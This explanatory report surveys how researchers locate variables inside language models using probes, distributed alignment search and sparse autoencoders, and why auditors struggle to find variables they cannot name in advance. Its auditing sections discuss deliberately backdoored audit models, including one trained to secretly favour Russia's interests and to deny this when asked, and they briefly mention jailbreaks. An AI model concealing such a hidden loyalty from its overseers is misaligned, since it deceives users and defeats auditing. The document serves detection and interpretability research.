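# Supervised and unsupervised localization of variables in language models when the target is not known in advance

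## What it means to locate a variable inside a language model

Locating a variable in a language model means finding the part of the model's internal state that carries the variable and through which the variable affects the output. The variable might be the country a city belongs to, the truth of a statement, or the side an answer favors in a dispute. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network. An engineer who has located a variable can monitor it while the model runs, or change it. An auditor examines a model for behavior that nobody has reported, and hopes to find variables that nobody has thought to look for. The most accurate methods help the engineer much more than the auditor, because the user must specify the variable in advance.

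### Activations, directions and subspaces

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a list of numbers called an activation. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) searched the activations of Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. They looked in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds its result to. This is a natural place to search because each layer passes its results to later layers through that total.

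Most of the 4,096 numbers in an activation don't stand for a single concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that one number (a "neuron") often responds strongly to several concepts with no visible connection between them. One proposed explanation, which the survey calls a hypothesis, is that models represent more concepts than they have numbers, so the concepts have to share numbers.

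Researchers therefore look at weighted combinations of the numbers. A direction is a fixed set of weights, one for each number in the activation, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The projection is the sum of the activation's numbers, each multiplied by its weight, and it measures how far the activation extends along that direction. For example, if an activation had only two numbers, (1, 2), its projection onto the direction (0.6, 0.8) would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

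A subspace is a set of directions plus everything one can build by adding multiples of them. A one-dimensional subspace is a single direction. Some quantities seem to need more than one direction, so searching for a single one can mislead. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that classifiers trained on different data may find different directions, each capturing part of the same larger subspace. Some quantities may not fit a subspace well. Barez and colleagues cite a fair number of counterexamples to the idea that models represent quantities linearly, and treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings.

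### Variables and counterfactual pairs

A variable is a quantity in a simplified causal account of what a language model does. The model's activations have no labels, so a label like "country" comes from that account. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) build such accounts from variables. Each variable has a set of possible values and a rule for computing its value from the variables that feed into it.

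Suppose a model continues the prompt "People in Paris speak" with "French". It might use the city to determine the country and then the country to determine the language, or it might determine the country and the language separately from the city. Both mechanisms produce "French" for Paris and "Japanese" for Tokyo, so we can't distinguish them with ordinary prompts, except for places like Montreal, where the country doesn't determine the language. We can distinguish them by changing the country inside the model to Japan while leaving the city as Paris. If the model uses the country to determine the language, its answer will change to "Japanese", but if it determines the language separately, its answer will still be "French".

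A counterfactual pair makes this kind of disagreement testable. It consists of two inputs, a base and a source, that differ in the value of a chosen variable, along with the output expected for the base if its value were replaced with the source's. For the variable "language", the base could be "People in Paris speak", the source "Tokyo is a large city", and the expected output "Japanese". For the variable "country", the expected output for the same two sentences depends on which account the investigator has in mind, so the investigator has to choose an account first.

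### The interchange intervention

An interchange intervention carries out the swap inside the model. The investigator runs the model on the source input and records the activation at a chosen layer and token. The investigator then runs the model on the base input up to the same layer, replaces part of the base activation with the matching part of the source activation, and lets the model finish. If the output changes to the expected one, the replaced part behaves as the variable should.

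The part can be a whole activation, a few neurons or a subspace. With one direction the arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. Let the base activation be (1, 2), the source activation (3, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8). The base projection is 2.2, as above. The source projection is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. The base therefore has to gain 0.4 along the direction, and 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) is (0.24, 0.32):

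(1, 2) + (0.24, 0.32) = (1.24, 2.32)

The edited activation has a projection of 0.6 × 1.24 + 0.8 × 2.32 = 2.6, which matches the source. Its projection onto the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) is still 0.4, as in the base, whereas the source's is −1.8. Both neurons' values have changed, but the activation has moved only along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Replacing the whole activation would have given (3, 1) and copied everything the model had computed about the source at that point.

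For a base activation *b*, a source activation *s* and a direction *u*, the edited activation is *b* + (*s*·*u* − *b*·*u*)*u*, where the dot stands for projection. For a subspace of several mutually perpendicular directions, the edit adds a correction of this form for each direction.

A poor choice of direction can hide a variable that is present. Geiger and colleagues show this with a tiny network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only when both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs after a rotation of 20 degrees, and the network outputs "true" when the neurons sum to more than 1.8. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping in the source's first input should change the output to "true". Swapping the first neuron raises the sum from 0.60 to 1.54, still below the threshold, so the output stays "false". Swapping along the direction that undoes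 the rotation raises the sum to 1.88, and the output becomes "true". Someone who tested only individual neurons would wrongly conclude that the network has no separate variable for its first input.

The procedure is much the same on a real model. Huang and colleagues run Llama2-7B on "Paris is in the continent of", swap in part of the activation from "Tokyo is a large city", and check whether "Europe" changes to "Asia". They then make the same swap while the model processes "People in Paris speak". If the first answer changes but the second is still "French", that part of the activation carries the continent without the language. They were able to separate continent from language in this way, but all five supervised methods they tried had trouble changing país or language without changing the other. This could be because the model itself links the two, since under the chain account changing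 the country should also change the language. It could also be because they looked only at the last token of the city's name.

A single successful swap is weak evidence, so researchers run many pairs and report the share in which the output changes as the account predicts. Geiger and colleagues call this share interchange intervention accuracy. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition between localization methods, calls it faithfulness. A high score covers only the pairs tested. *PLOT* (2026), a paper on speeding up the search, notes that such a score supports the proposed match on those pairs but does not establish that the match is exact.

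Joshi and colleagues set similar limits on what an investigator can conclude from a study of refusal, a model's habit of declining harmful requests. If editing an activation changes how often the model refuses, the investigator can say that editing there changes refusal under the conditions tested. The investigator can't conclude from this that they have found *the* mechanism of refusal, since another pathway might work equally well, or that the edit will still work against a new way of tricking the model.

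An activation can also contain information that the model doesn't use. A probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a labeled property from activations, shows only that the property is readable. Localization, in the sense used here, also requires being able to control the model's output through that information. If some direction held a copy of the country that no later layer used, a probe would find it, but an interchange along it would change nothing. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured this gap between reading and control in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, under instructions to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They split its activations into thousands of components and ranked these twice, by how closely they lined up with a truth probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Deleting 16 components that ranked high on both lists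 flipped 13% of the answers, and deleting 54 flipped 27%. Deleting 16 that ranked high only on the probe list flipped 6%, and deleting 16 random ones flipped 1%. The components from the probe list alone therefore had some effect, and when the team chose components on half the data and tested them on the other half, the difference between the two groups shrank to 12% against 8.5%. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, reports a larger gap in the Pythia models. A probe could read the target almost perfectly from early in training, yet adding the probe's direction to the activations had no more effect than a random push in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage. One fixed push at one place is a blunt test, though, and a null result does not prove that the model doesn't use the information. The gap also varies between models. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language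 Models* (2026), reading and control both worked fairly well in two Llama models, whereas in Qwen3 14B the information could often be read but gave little control.

### Two families of methods

Methods for finding the right part of an activation differ in what the investigator has to supply. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches. An investigator can propose concepts that the network might use and look for components that match them, or take the network apart first and then try to work out what each component does.

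In supervised search, the investigator names a variable before looking for it, so the result is already labeled. To find the variable for the language spoken in a city, the investigator supplies prompts about many cities and, for each pair of prompts, the output expected after the variable's value is swapped between them. Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced by Geiger and colleagues, then adjusts a candidate subspace until swapping the activations in it produces those outputs as often as possible.

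Unsupervised methods start from activations alone, usually a large collection from ordinary text, and return a list of components for someone to interpret. The main example is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Nobody has to specify the dictionary's contents beforehand. But rebuilding an activation does not settle what its pieces mean, because different sets of directions can rebuild it equally well. For example, the activation (1, 2) equals both 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) and 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.4 × (−0.8, 0.6). Preferring descriptions with few active entries narrows the choice, but Joshi and colleagues argue that it does not single out one answer without further assumptions about the data. They also argue that a person who interprets the output of an unlabeled method reintroduces the supervision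 the method appears to avoid.

A method that needs no list of concepts is still worth having, because a model may compute with quantities that would not occur to a person. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. A person might expect the network to carry digits, but a supervised search for the carried digit would have targeted the wrong variable.

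Barez and colleagues conclude that supervised methods often do better than SAEs at detecting concepts and at steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change what the model writes. Huang and colleagues likewise found that the methods that learned from expected outputs isolated attributes such as country and continent better than the unsupervised methods did. However, according to Barez and colleagues, supervised methods need labeled data for every concept and cannot discover one that nobody has proposed.

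The accurate methods are close to unusable for an auditor because they require specifying in advance the variable the auditor is trying to discover. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of models for practice audits, including one with what the paper calls a secret loyalty. That model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, was trained to show a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and then trained further not to admit this when asked. To run a supervised search on it, an auditor would write pairs of policy questions that differ only in whether Russia's interests are at stake, and would state how the answer should change if that one fact were swapped. Given enough such pairs, the search might well find the subspace. But to write them, the auditor must already suspect that the model has a loyalty, that the country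 is Russia, and that policy discussions bring it out, which is most of what the audit is meant to find out.

It is also hard to find the right hypothesis by going through the obvious ones. For example, other models in the same collection grow steadily more defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects, or give only positive feedback to researchers from one AI company. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis but hard to find the right hypothesis among many possibilities.

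An unsupervised dictionary could lead an auditor to an entry that responds to Russian foreign policy even if nobody had asked about Russia. The dictionary has to contain such an entry, though, and the auditor has to notice it among thousands of others. Any model that can discuss Russia presumably has some direction that is active when the text concerns Russia, so finding one shows only that the information is readable. To show that the model uses it in favoring Russia, the auditor still has to change the direction and check whether the answers become more or less favorable to the country.

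## Settling how much is already known about the variable

Few investigators start out knowing nothing. Some can name the variable they want to find and write examples of it. Others can name it but have no data that distinguish it from another variable that always changes with it. Others know only the behavior they want to explain, and an auditor with a new model may have only a worry that something is wrong. Each situation calls for different methods, and much of the disagreement about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) arises because people have different situations in mind.

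### From a named variable to a general worry

The search is easiest when the variable has a name and the investigator can change it at will. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had such a variable when they tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. They could change a prompt's intent while keeping most of its wording. For example, adding an instruction to count the words in a harmful request makes the prompt harmless, although it still looks dangerous. A jailbreak, a passage meant to trick a model into complying, can also make a harmful request look innocent.

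With examples like these, an investigator can train a probe or write counterfactual pairs for distributed alignment search (DAS). Such a variable can also be used to evaluate unsupervised methods. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) evaluated sparse autoencoders by comparing them with dictionaries computed from concepts already known to be relevant.

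Researchers may be able to name a variable but have no data in which it varies separately from another. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, gives the example of a model that might report the answer it has computed to be correct, or might report the answer it expects people to consider correct. If an investigator collects questions whose answers people have already checked, the truth and what people believe are the same on every question. A probe that tracks either one then gets a perfect score, and the investigator can't tell from the data which one it learned. Counterfactual pairs have the same problem, because changing the true answer also changes what people believe.

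The obvious remedy is to find examples where the two quantities differ. If there are none, the investigator can turn to an SAE, which learned its dictionary from other text and may have put the two quantities in separate latents (entries of the dictionary). A person then reads what each latent responds to and decides which one matches the intended variable. This method relies heavily on that person's interpretation. A latent for "true" and a latent for "true according to well-informed people" could respond to exactly the same sentences, and then the person could not tell which is which, just as the probe's training examples could not distinguish the two quantities.

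Investigators can often describe a behavior without knowing its cause. For example, the language model Tulu 3 writes "I hope it is correct" in some of its answers to math problems. The trigger could be the difficulty of the problem, its topic or many other things. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) searched the model's training data for properties that occur together unexpectedly, and found that the trigger was a particular way of formatting the prompt. For a question like this, a useful method produces many candidate causes and ranks them by how well they account for the behavior.

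An auditor with only a general worry has no specific behavior to rank candidates against. One way to find such a behavior is model diffing, which means running two models, such as a new release and its predecessor, on the same prompts and listing the systematic differences in their replies. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, recommend it because ordinary evaluations detect only what their designers built them to measure. But model diffing can find only differences that appear on the auditor's prompts. When they tried two diffing methods on a model trained to assume that its user is a woman, neither detected the assumption, because it never surfaced in the replies.

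An auditor can move from one of these situations to another within a single audit. If a comparison of two model versions shows that the new one gives vaguer answers about some countries, the auditor has a behavior to explain. A list of candidates may then suggest that the answers depend on a country's relations with Russia. The auditor now has a named variable and can write pairs of questions that vary it.

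### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, divide the uses of SAEs by whether the concept is an input to the task or its output. To detect mentions of dogs, make a model less sycophantic, or remove its knowledge of dangerous biology, a user has to name the concept first, so the concept is an input. SAEs have done worse than simpler methods on these tasks. The concept is the output when a user wants to find out which properties of a headline make people click on it. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are strong on questions of this second kind, and that the poor results on named concepts are no reason to give up on SAEs.

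They offer reasons why SAEs do worse. An SAE reconstructs an activation imperfectly, so a classifier that reads its latents has less information than one that reads the activation itself. In steering, SAEs are compared with prompting, and developers train models to do what prompts ask. These advantages of probes and prompts don't help someone who does not yet have a concept to train a probe on or put in a prompt.

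Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the investigator cannot specify that it is the one that answers the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. Everyone knows what surprise is, but a researcher may not know that surprise gets people to click. The model with a secret loyalty fits this definition well, because any auditor understands "Russia's geopolitical interests" but may not think of it. The Fourier-based method that a small network learned for modular addition fits less well, because Peng and colleagues treat a concept as something one can describe in ordinary language, and they rely on a language model to write the description. An SAE might have latents for a quantity that nobody has a word for, but the descriptions would probably be poor.

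In the headline study, the researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the text and selected the latents that best predicted clicks. A language model then described what each latent responded to, and each description became a hypothesis, such as "headlines that express surprise get more clicks". This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or direct prompting of a language model, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

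An unreliable latent matters much less here than in detection, because the researcher can check the hypothesis without it. Suppose 100 headlines express surprise and a latent responds to only 60 of them. It would miss 40% of them as a detector, but it may still be good enough as a source of ideas, since a person who reads those 60 can guess that surprise is what they have in common. A language model can then mark every surprising headline, including the 40 the latent missed, and the researcher can compare clicks between the surprising headlines and the rest.

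This is a good argument, but the check only removes bad candidates. It cannot find a concept that has no latent in the SAE, or one whose latent nobody selected. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their evaluation, which scores the differences a method reports but cannot count the ones it missed. The check also requires data to test the candidates against. The headline researchers had click counts, but an auditor with only a general worry has no comparable data.

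To localize a variable, the investigator still has to intervene on the model. In a study of rhyming that Peng and colleagues describe, a model wrote a first line ending in "grab it" and a second ending in "rabbit". A component for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that the model was planning its rhyme. The researchers confirmed this by intervening on the activations.

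Peng and colleagues also answer two objections. The first accepts the distinction but holds that the important problems, such as steering, all involve known concepts. They reply that auditing, medicine and the social sciences raise many questions for which nobody has the concept yet, such as what information from a court hearing judges use when they decide on bail. The second objection is that the division is too neat, and here they concede a good deal. They don't rule out that SAEs will become competitive on known concepts, and they cite some recent work in which SAEs did fairly well.

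### The dispute over Google DeepMind's results

In 2025, when the argument was already under way, Smith and colleagues reported that probes trained directly on Gemma's activations detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even with jailbreaks absent from their training data. Probes that used a few SAE latents transferred less well, although Smith and colleagues had expected them to transfer better. Because of this result and other groups' negative results, the team put less effort into SAEs, but still thought them promising for exploring unexplained failures.

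In the discussion that followed, Neel Nanda, one of the team, said people had hoped that SAEs would find problems nobody had anticipated, represent each concept cleanly and, ideally, break a model down completely into such concepts. Nanda said the experiments tested the last two hopes, and that finding the unanticipated "remains promising". Nanda also said that most of the interesting applications of SAEs were in discovery and generating hypotheses. Nanda was unsure whether this should be the field's central focus, leaning toward yes but seeing good arguments on both sides.

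Peng's group and Nanda roughly agree about where SAEs are most useful, but they disagree about whether failures on known concepts should worry someone looking for unknown ones. Nanda took the gap between the two kinds of probe as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concept, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the SAEs were poor. If the SAEs were poor, an auditor has less reason to trust that they have entries for concepts nobody has thought of, since they lacked a clean entry for one that everyone knew to look for.

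Marks thought the test was weaker evidence about the dictionaries than Nanda did, because even an SAE that broke activations down perfectly might not yield probes that generalize better than ordinary ones. Marks also had modest hopes for SAEs from the start, treating them as an elaborate form of clustering, and argued that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should already be useful. A rough latent may be enough for discovery, because an auditor only needs it to respond often enough to be noticed, which is much easier than matching a probe.

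Marks's larger disagreement was about what interpretability is for. Marks guessed that only about 35% of its expected value lies in discovering problems that nobody anticipated. Most of it, in Marks's view, lies in overseeing how a model reaches its answers when no data isolate the reasoning involved. In such cases the variable has a name but never changes alone. Marks and coauthors had worked on a small example, a classifier of professions trained on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. Marks was not sure that interpretability helps anyone notice that the classifier might confuse gender with profession, but saw SAEs as a way to remove gender, once someone has noticed the problem, without labeled data that isolate it. Marks conceded that deleting gendered words had also worked well there, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

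Another participant doubted that the problem would come up in practice, because a developer could put the considerable effort that interpretability research takes into creating the missing data instead. This is surely right for the biographies, since female professors and male nurses are not hard to find. It works less well for truth and belief. An investigator can separate the truth from popular opinion by collecting questions that most people get wrong and specialists get right. But to separate the truth from what the best-informed people believe, someone would have to label questions on which those people are mistaken, and nobody can do that reliably. Marks's argument applies only when some obstacle like this prevents people from collecting more data. How much of interpretability's value depends on such obstacles is a matter of judgment, and the 35% is a guess.

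### How well the distinction fits the results

SAEs tend to lose to other methods when the user names the concept and win when the user doesn't, but there are exceptions in both cases.

For variables known in advance, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got much better steering from SAEs by changing how they chose the latents. They took posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents whose activity matched a tag. Steering with these latents came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but still fell short of prompting. Some of the earlier failure therefore came from bad labels rather than from the dictionary. However, the procedure discarded latents that seemed to have little effect on the output and then kept only the 50 best matches between a latent and a tag, so the concept a user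 wants may not be among them.

Simpler methods have also done well at discovery. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to find spurious correlations and poor-quality data, then got similar results without them. The Google DeepMind team's SAEs revealed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as a tendency to end in brackets, but the team thought they could plausibly have found these by other means given more time. Marks added that semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, had been a good baseline in an auditing exercise.

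Kempf and colleagues made the most direct comparison between an SAE method and a simpler one. In the simpler method, a language model describes how two models' replies to the same prompt differ, and the descriptions are grouped and summarized. The SAE method passes the replies through a separate "reader" model and picks out the latents that are active much more often on one model's replies than on the other's. Across three pairs of models, the two methods were about equally accurate. Both detected that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, but only the simpler method detected that the model's replies had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68. The SAE method tended to identify details, such as more frequent use of the "|" character, where the simpler method identified greater use of tables.

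Jiang and colleagues had more success with SAEs, mainly on larger problems. When they compared one model with nine others, the SAE method found bigger differences than language models did, and a larger share of its findings held up. It also cost between a half and an eighth as much, partly because the latents for each reply need computing only once. With two models, the methods did about equally well, which agrees with Kempf and colleagues' findings. In another test, Jiang and colleagues hid 10 texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the combinations, but whether a language model found them depended on the order of the texts.

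The distinction therefore explains SAEs' losses better than their wins. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) observes that most criticism of SAEs still leaves them a comparative advantage in discovery. This advantage is relative to their performance at detection, so a language model with a good prompt could still match or beat them at discovery. The size of the search also seems to matter. A language model can read two sets of replies and describe how they differ, but it is less reliable when the pattern is rare or there are many sets to compare.

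Neither comparison settles how useful SAEs are for localization, because both groups used an SAE to label text, and the SAE came from a reader model rather than the model under study. Both methods would miss a variable that affects the studied model's activations but seldom its wording. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption about the user's gender.

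*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Google DeepMind, 2025) recommends starting with prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and using more complex methods only after these have failed. This order is sensible, and the table applies it to each state of knowledge.

| What the investigator has | Where to start | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A named variable and examples that vary it | A probe to read it, then DAS to test control | The examples also vary something else |
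| A named variable that always changes with another | New examples that separate the two or, failing that, SAE latents sorted by hand | The latents look alike on all the available text |
| A behavior to explain | Causes proposed by a language model, then SAE latents ranked by how well they predict the behavior | The right variable never makes the list |
| A general worry | A comparison with another version of the model on varied prompts, then a search of its activations | The behavior never appears on the chosen prompts |

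## Searching for a variable that can be named

An investigator who can name a variable and write examples that vary it can leave much of the search to an optimizer, usually with distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS returns a subspace even if the investigator's causal account of the model is wrong, so checking that the subspace carries the intended variable is harder than finding it.

### How DAS works

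*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a task simple enough to work through by hand. The prompt for Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, is an instruction to answer "yes" only if an item costs between two amounts, followed by a price.

The investigator first writes a causal account of how the model might do the task. In one account, Alpaca checks whether the price is above the lower amount, stores the result as a true-or-false variable, and combines it with a check against the upper amount. The account must give the variable's possible values and the answer that follows from each.

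The next step is to build counterfactual pairs. Suppose the range is $2 to $6. The base price of $1 is too low and the source price of $9 is too high, so the answer to both is "no". The source passes the check against the lower amount. If the base had that result, it would pass both checks, so the expected output after the swap is "yes". This pair is useful because a subspace that only copied the source's answer would produce "no" instead.

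The investigator then chooses a layer, a token position and a number of directions, *k*. Wu and colleagues tried seven of Alpaca's 32 layers and every token from the first digit of the price onward. They also tried the token just before the price as a control, since Alpaca has not yet processed the price at that point.

DAS learns the directions themselves. Let *R* be a matrix whose *k* rows are perpendicular directions of length 1. For a base activation *b* and a source activation *s*, the edited activation is

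*b* + *R*ᵀ(*Rs* − *Rb*)

Here *Rs* and *Rb* are the two activations' projections onto the *k* directions, and *R*ᵀ turns the difference between them into a change in the activation. With one direction, this is the formula used earlier for an interchange along *u*. The model continues from the edited activation and gives some probability, *p*(*y*), to the expected output *y*. The loss adds up the following quantity over all the training pairs:

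*L*(*R*) = −Σ log *p*(*y*)

A pair adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gives the expected output a probability of 90%, and about 2.3 if the probability is 10%. Gradient descent computes which small changes to *R* would lower the loss, makes them, and repeats. The model's weights stay fixed.

Finally, the investigator runs the swap on new pairs and reports the share in which the output matches the prediction. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) looked for variables such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, using pairs like "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are". They learned one direction at a time, in only 100 training steps of four pairs each, and tested it on 100 new pairs. A direction learned from one language often controlled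 the same grammatical choice in others, which suggests that the models reuse it across languages.

A score is easier to interpret beside the scores of rival accounts. Wu and colleagues tested four accounts of Alpaca, each of which would solve the pricing task. The account with a check against the lower amount reached 90% at its best location, and one with separate variables for both checks reached 86%. An account based on the midpoint of the range reached 70%, and one that stored the whole range as a single variable reached 72%. A random choice of directions scored about 50% on the first two accounts and about 60% on the last two, so the last two beat this baseline by much less. The baseline is higher for the weaker accounts because they predict fewer changes in the answer, so a swap that does nothing matches their predictions more often.

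The subspace for the lower check also worked on prompts outside its training data, scoring 95% on the range $2.51 to $5.51 after training on the range $5.49 to $8.49. One would expect this of a true-or-false variable, which should not depend on the particular amounts.

### Learning the size and the position

DAS leaves the number of directions to the investigator. An activation in Alpaca has 4,096 numbers, so trying every size would take thousands of searches. Boundless DAS, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the Alpaca study, learns the size along with the directions. It rotates the whole activation into 4,096 new coordinates and learns a start and an end boundary for the block of coordinates to swap. Coordinate number *i* gets the weight

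*m* = σ((*i* − start)/β) × σ((end − *i*)/β)

where σ is a smooth step that rises from 0 to 1. The edited activation takes a share *m* of each coordinate from the source and the remaining 1 − *m* from the base. The constant β controls how sharp the boundary is. If the block runs from 0 to 100 and β is 10, coordinate 90 has a weight of about 0.73 and coordinate 110 about 0.27. Gradient descent can therefore move the boundary gradually, since a small shift changes the weights a little. Training lowers β until nearly all the weights are 0 or 1, and the final test rounds them. In successful runs, each variable took up 5% to 10% of the activation. In failed runs, the block shrank to nothing.

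*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of token position. It trains a second network that reads a description, such as "the country of a city", and the studied model's activations on the base and the source. Given the base "Vienna is in" and the source "I love Paris", this network can match the last token of "Vienna" with "Paris". It also produces a vector *v* and reflects a shared starting subspace across the plane perpendicular to *v*, so different descriptions give different subspaces. Replacing the part of the "Vienna" activation that lies in the resulting subspace with the corresponding part of the "Paris" activation should then change the answer to "France".

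With this extra flexibility, the second network could earn a good score without isolating the described attribute, by learning to make a swap only when the base prompt asks about that attribute. Sun and colleagues prevented this by hiding the part of the base prompt that reveals the question. They also had to penalize the network for matching one source token with many base tokens. Without the penalty, it matched the end of the city's name with most of the base prompt, and the swap failed when they forced it to use one token at a time. In late layers, HyperDAS chose tokens that were not previously known to store attributes, such as punctuation in structured text. The model may store attributes there, or HyperDAS may have found another way to control its output.

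The table shows who supplies each part of the search.

| What the search needs | DAS | Boundless DAS | HyperDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The variable and its values | Investigator | Investigator | Investigator, with a description in words |
| The expected output after a swap | Investigator | Investigator | Investigator |
| Pairs that vary the variable | Investigator | Investigator | Investigator |
| Layer | Investigator | Investigator | Investigator |
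| Token position | Investigator | Investigator | Learned |
| Number of directions | Investigator | Learned | Investigator |

The automated variants make choices that an investigator could also make by trial and error. A model has a limited number of layers, tokens and subspace sizes, so anyone with good pairs can try many of them and compare the scores. There is no similar list of possible variables to try. A description like "whatever makes this model's answers slanted" would not help an auditor use HyperDAS, because training it requires the correct answer after each swap, and that answer depends on what causes the slant.

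### How a wrong variable can score 90%

Suppose a model secretly favors Russia when Russia's interests are at stake. An auditor studying the model has seen slanted answers about NATO and guesses that NATO triggers the slant. The auditor writes 100 pairs of policy questions, each with one question about school funding. The other question concerns NATO's expansion toward Russia in 90 pairs and Russian gas exports to China in the other 10. NATO and Russia's interests change together in the 90 pairs, but only Russia's interests change in the other 10, so if the auditor were right, a swap in those 10 would leave the answer unchanged.

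DAS may well find the subspace for Russia's interests, since swapping it gives the expected result in 90 of the 100 pairs. In the other 10, the swap adds or removes the slant when the auditor expected no change. The subspace scores 90% overall and 0% on the pairs that separate the two variables. An auditor who looked only at the average would conclude that the model has a NATO variable and that DAS had found it.

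Huang and colleagues and Boguraev and colleagues kept mainly the prompts that their models answered correctly. This common precaution is sensible when the right answer is a fact or a rule of grammar, but it could make this problem worse, because here the right answer comes from the auditor's account. A slanted answer about Russian gas would count as an error, and discarding the questions that got such answers would remove the 10 informative pairs and raise the score to 100%.

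The same problem occurs with real variables that tend to change together. When Huang and colleagues trained DAS to find the continent of a city in Llama2-7B, swapping the resulting subspace also changed the city's time zone 62% of the time. They therefore reported two scores, one for how often a swap changes the intended attribute and one for how often it leaves the others alone. They also added a loss term for leaving other attributes alone, using prompts about those attributes whose answers should stay the same. This multi-task version of DAS separated continent from time zone much better, although latitude and longitude remained entangled. But it requires the investigator to know even more in advance, because they have to list the attributes that the swap should leave alone and can't list one they haven't thought of.

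A subspace can score perfectly for a proposed variable and still be misdescribed by it. Geiger and colleagues studied a version of the language model BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and the proposed variable was whether the first word implies the second. DAS found a subspace that scored 100%. They then searched inside that subspace for the identity of the first word alone, which scored 97% to 98%. The subspace contained the two words, from which later layers could work out the relation, and no pair in the first search could have revealed this. The same check on a small network trained to compare pairs of objects scored 51%, about chance. That network seems to have stored whether two objects were equal, but not the objects themselves.

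### What a low score can mean

An investigator should consider several other explanations for a low score before concluding that the model does not use the proposed variable.

The training pairs may be too few or too alike. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied how GPT-2, a small language model, completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave some milk to". The correct answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once, and the model finds it partly by tracking which name came first. They found that DAS can overfit when its training sentences contain only a few names. A high score on the training pairs with a low score on new pairs suggests overfitting. If both scores are low, the cause is probably something else.

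Investigators may search in the wrong place. Geiger and colleagues' object-comparing network judged whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. In one setup, the variables for whether each pair matched scored 100% in the first layer, 57% in the second and 50%, which is chance, in the third, so a search of only the third layer would have missed them. A variable can also be spread over several components. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, searched GPT-2 for the order of the names and scored about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8. That layer's attention heads, which move information between tokens, each scored 0% when searched separately. The two most important heads together scored less than 20%.

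The subspace may also be too small, or the model may encode the variable in a way that no subspace captures. In the object-comparing network, one direction scored 88% and eight scored 100%. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, trained a similar network and found the same drop in the third layer when they used rotations, as DAS does. When they allowed more flexible, nonlinear maps, the score was nearly perfect in every layer. The later layers may encode the variables nonlinearly, but maps this flexible can also succeed when a network has no such variables, so the high score is not enough to show this.

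The model's own mistakes can also lower the score. Alpaca answered about 15% of the pricing questions incorrectly. On 1,000 questions it got wrong, the account with two checks scored 71%, compared with 86% in the main test. Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that Alpaca uses much the same mechanism on both sets of questions and narrowly misses the right answer on some.

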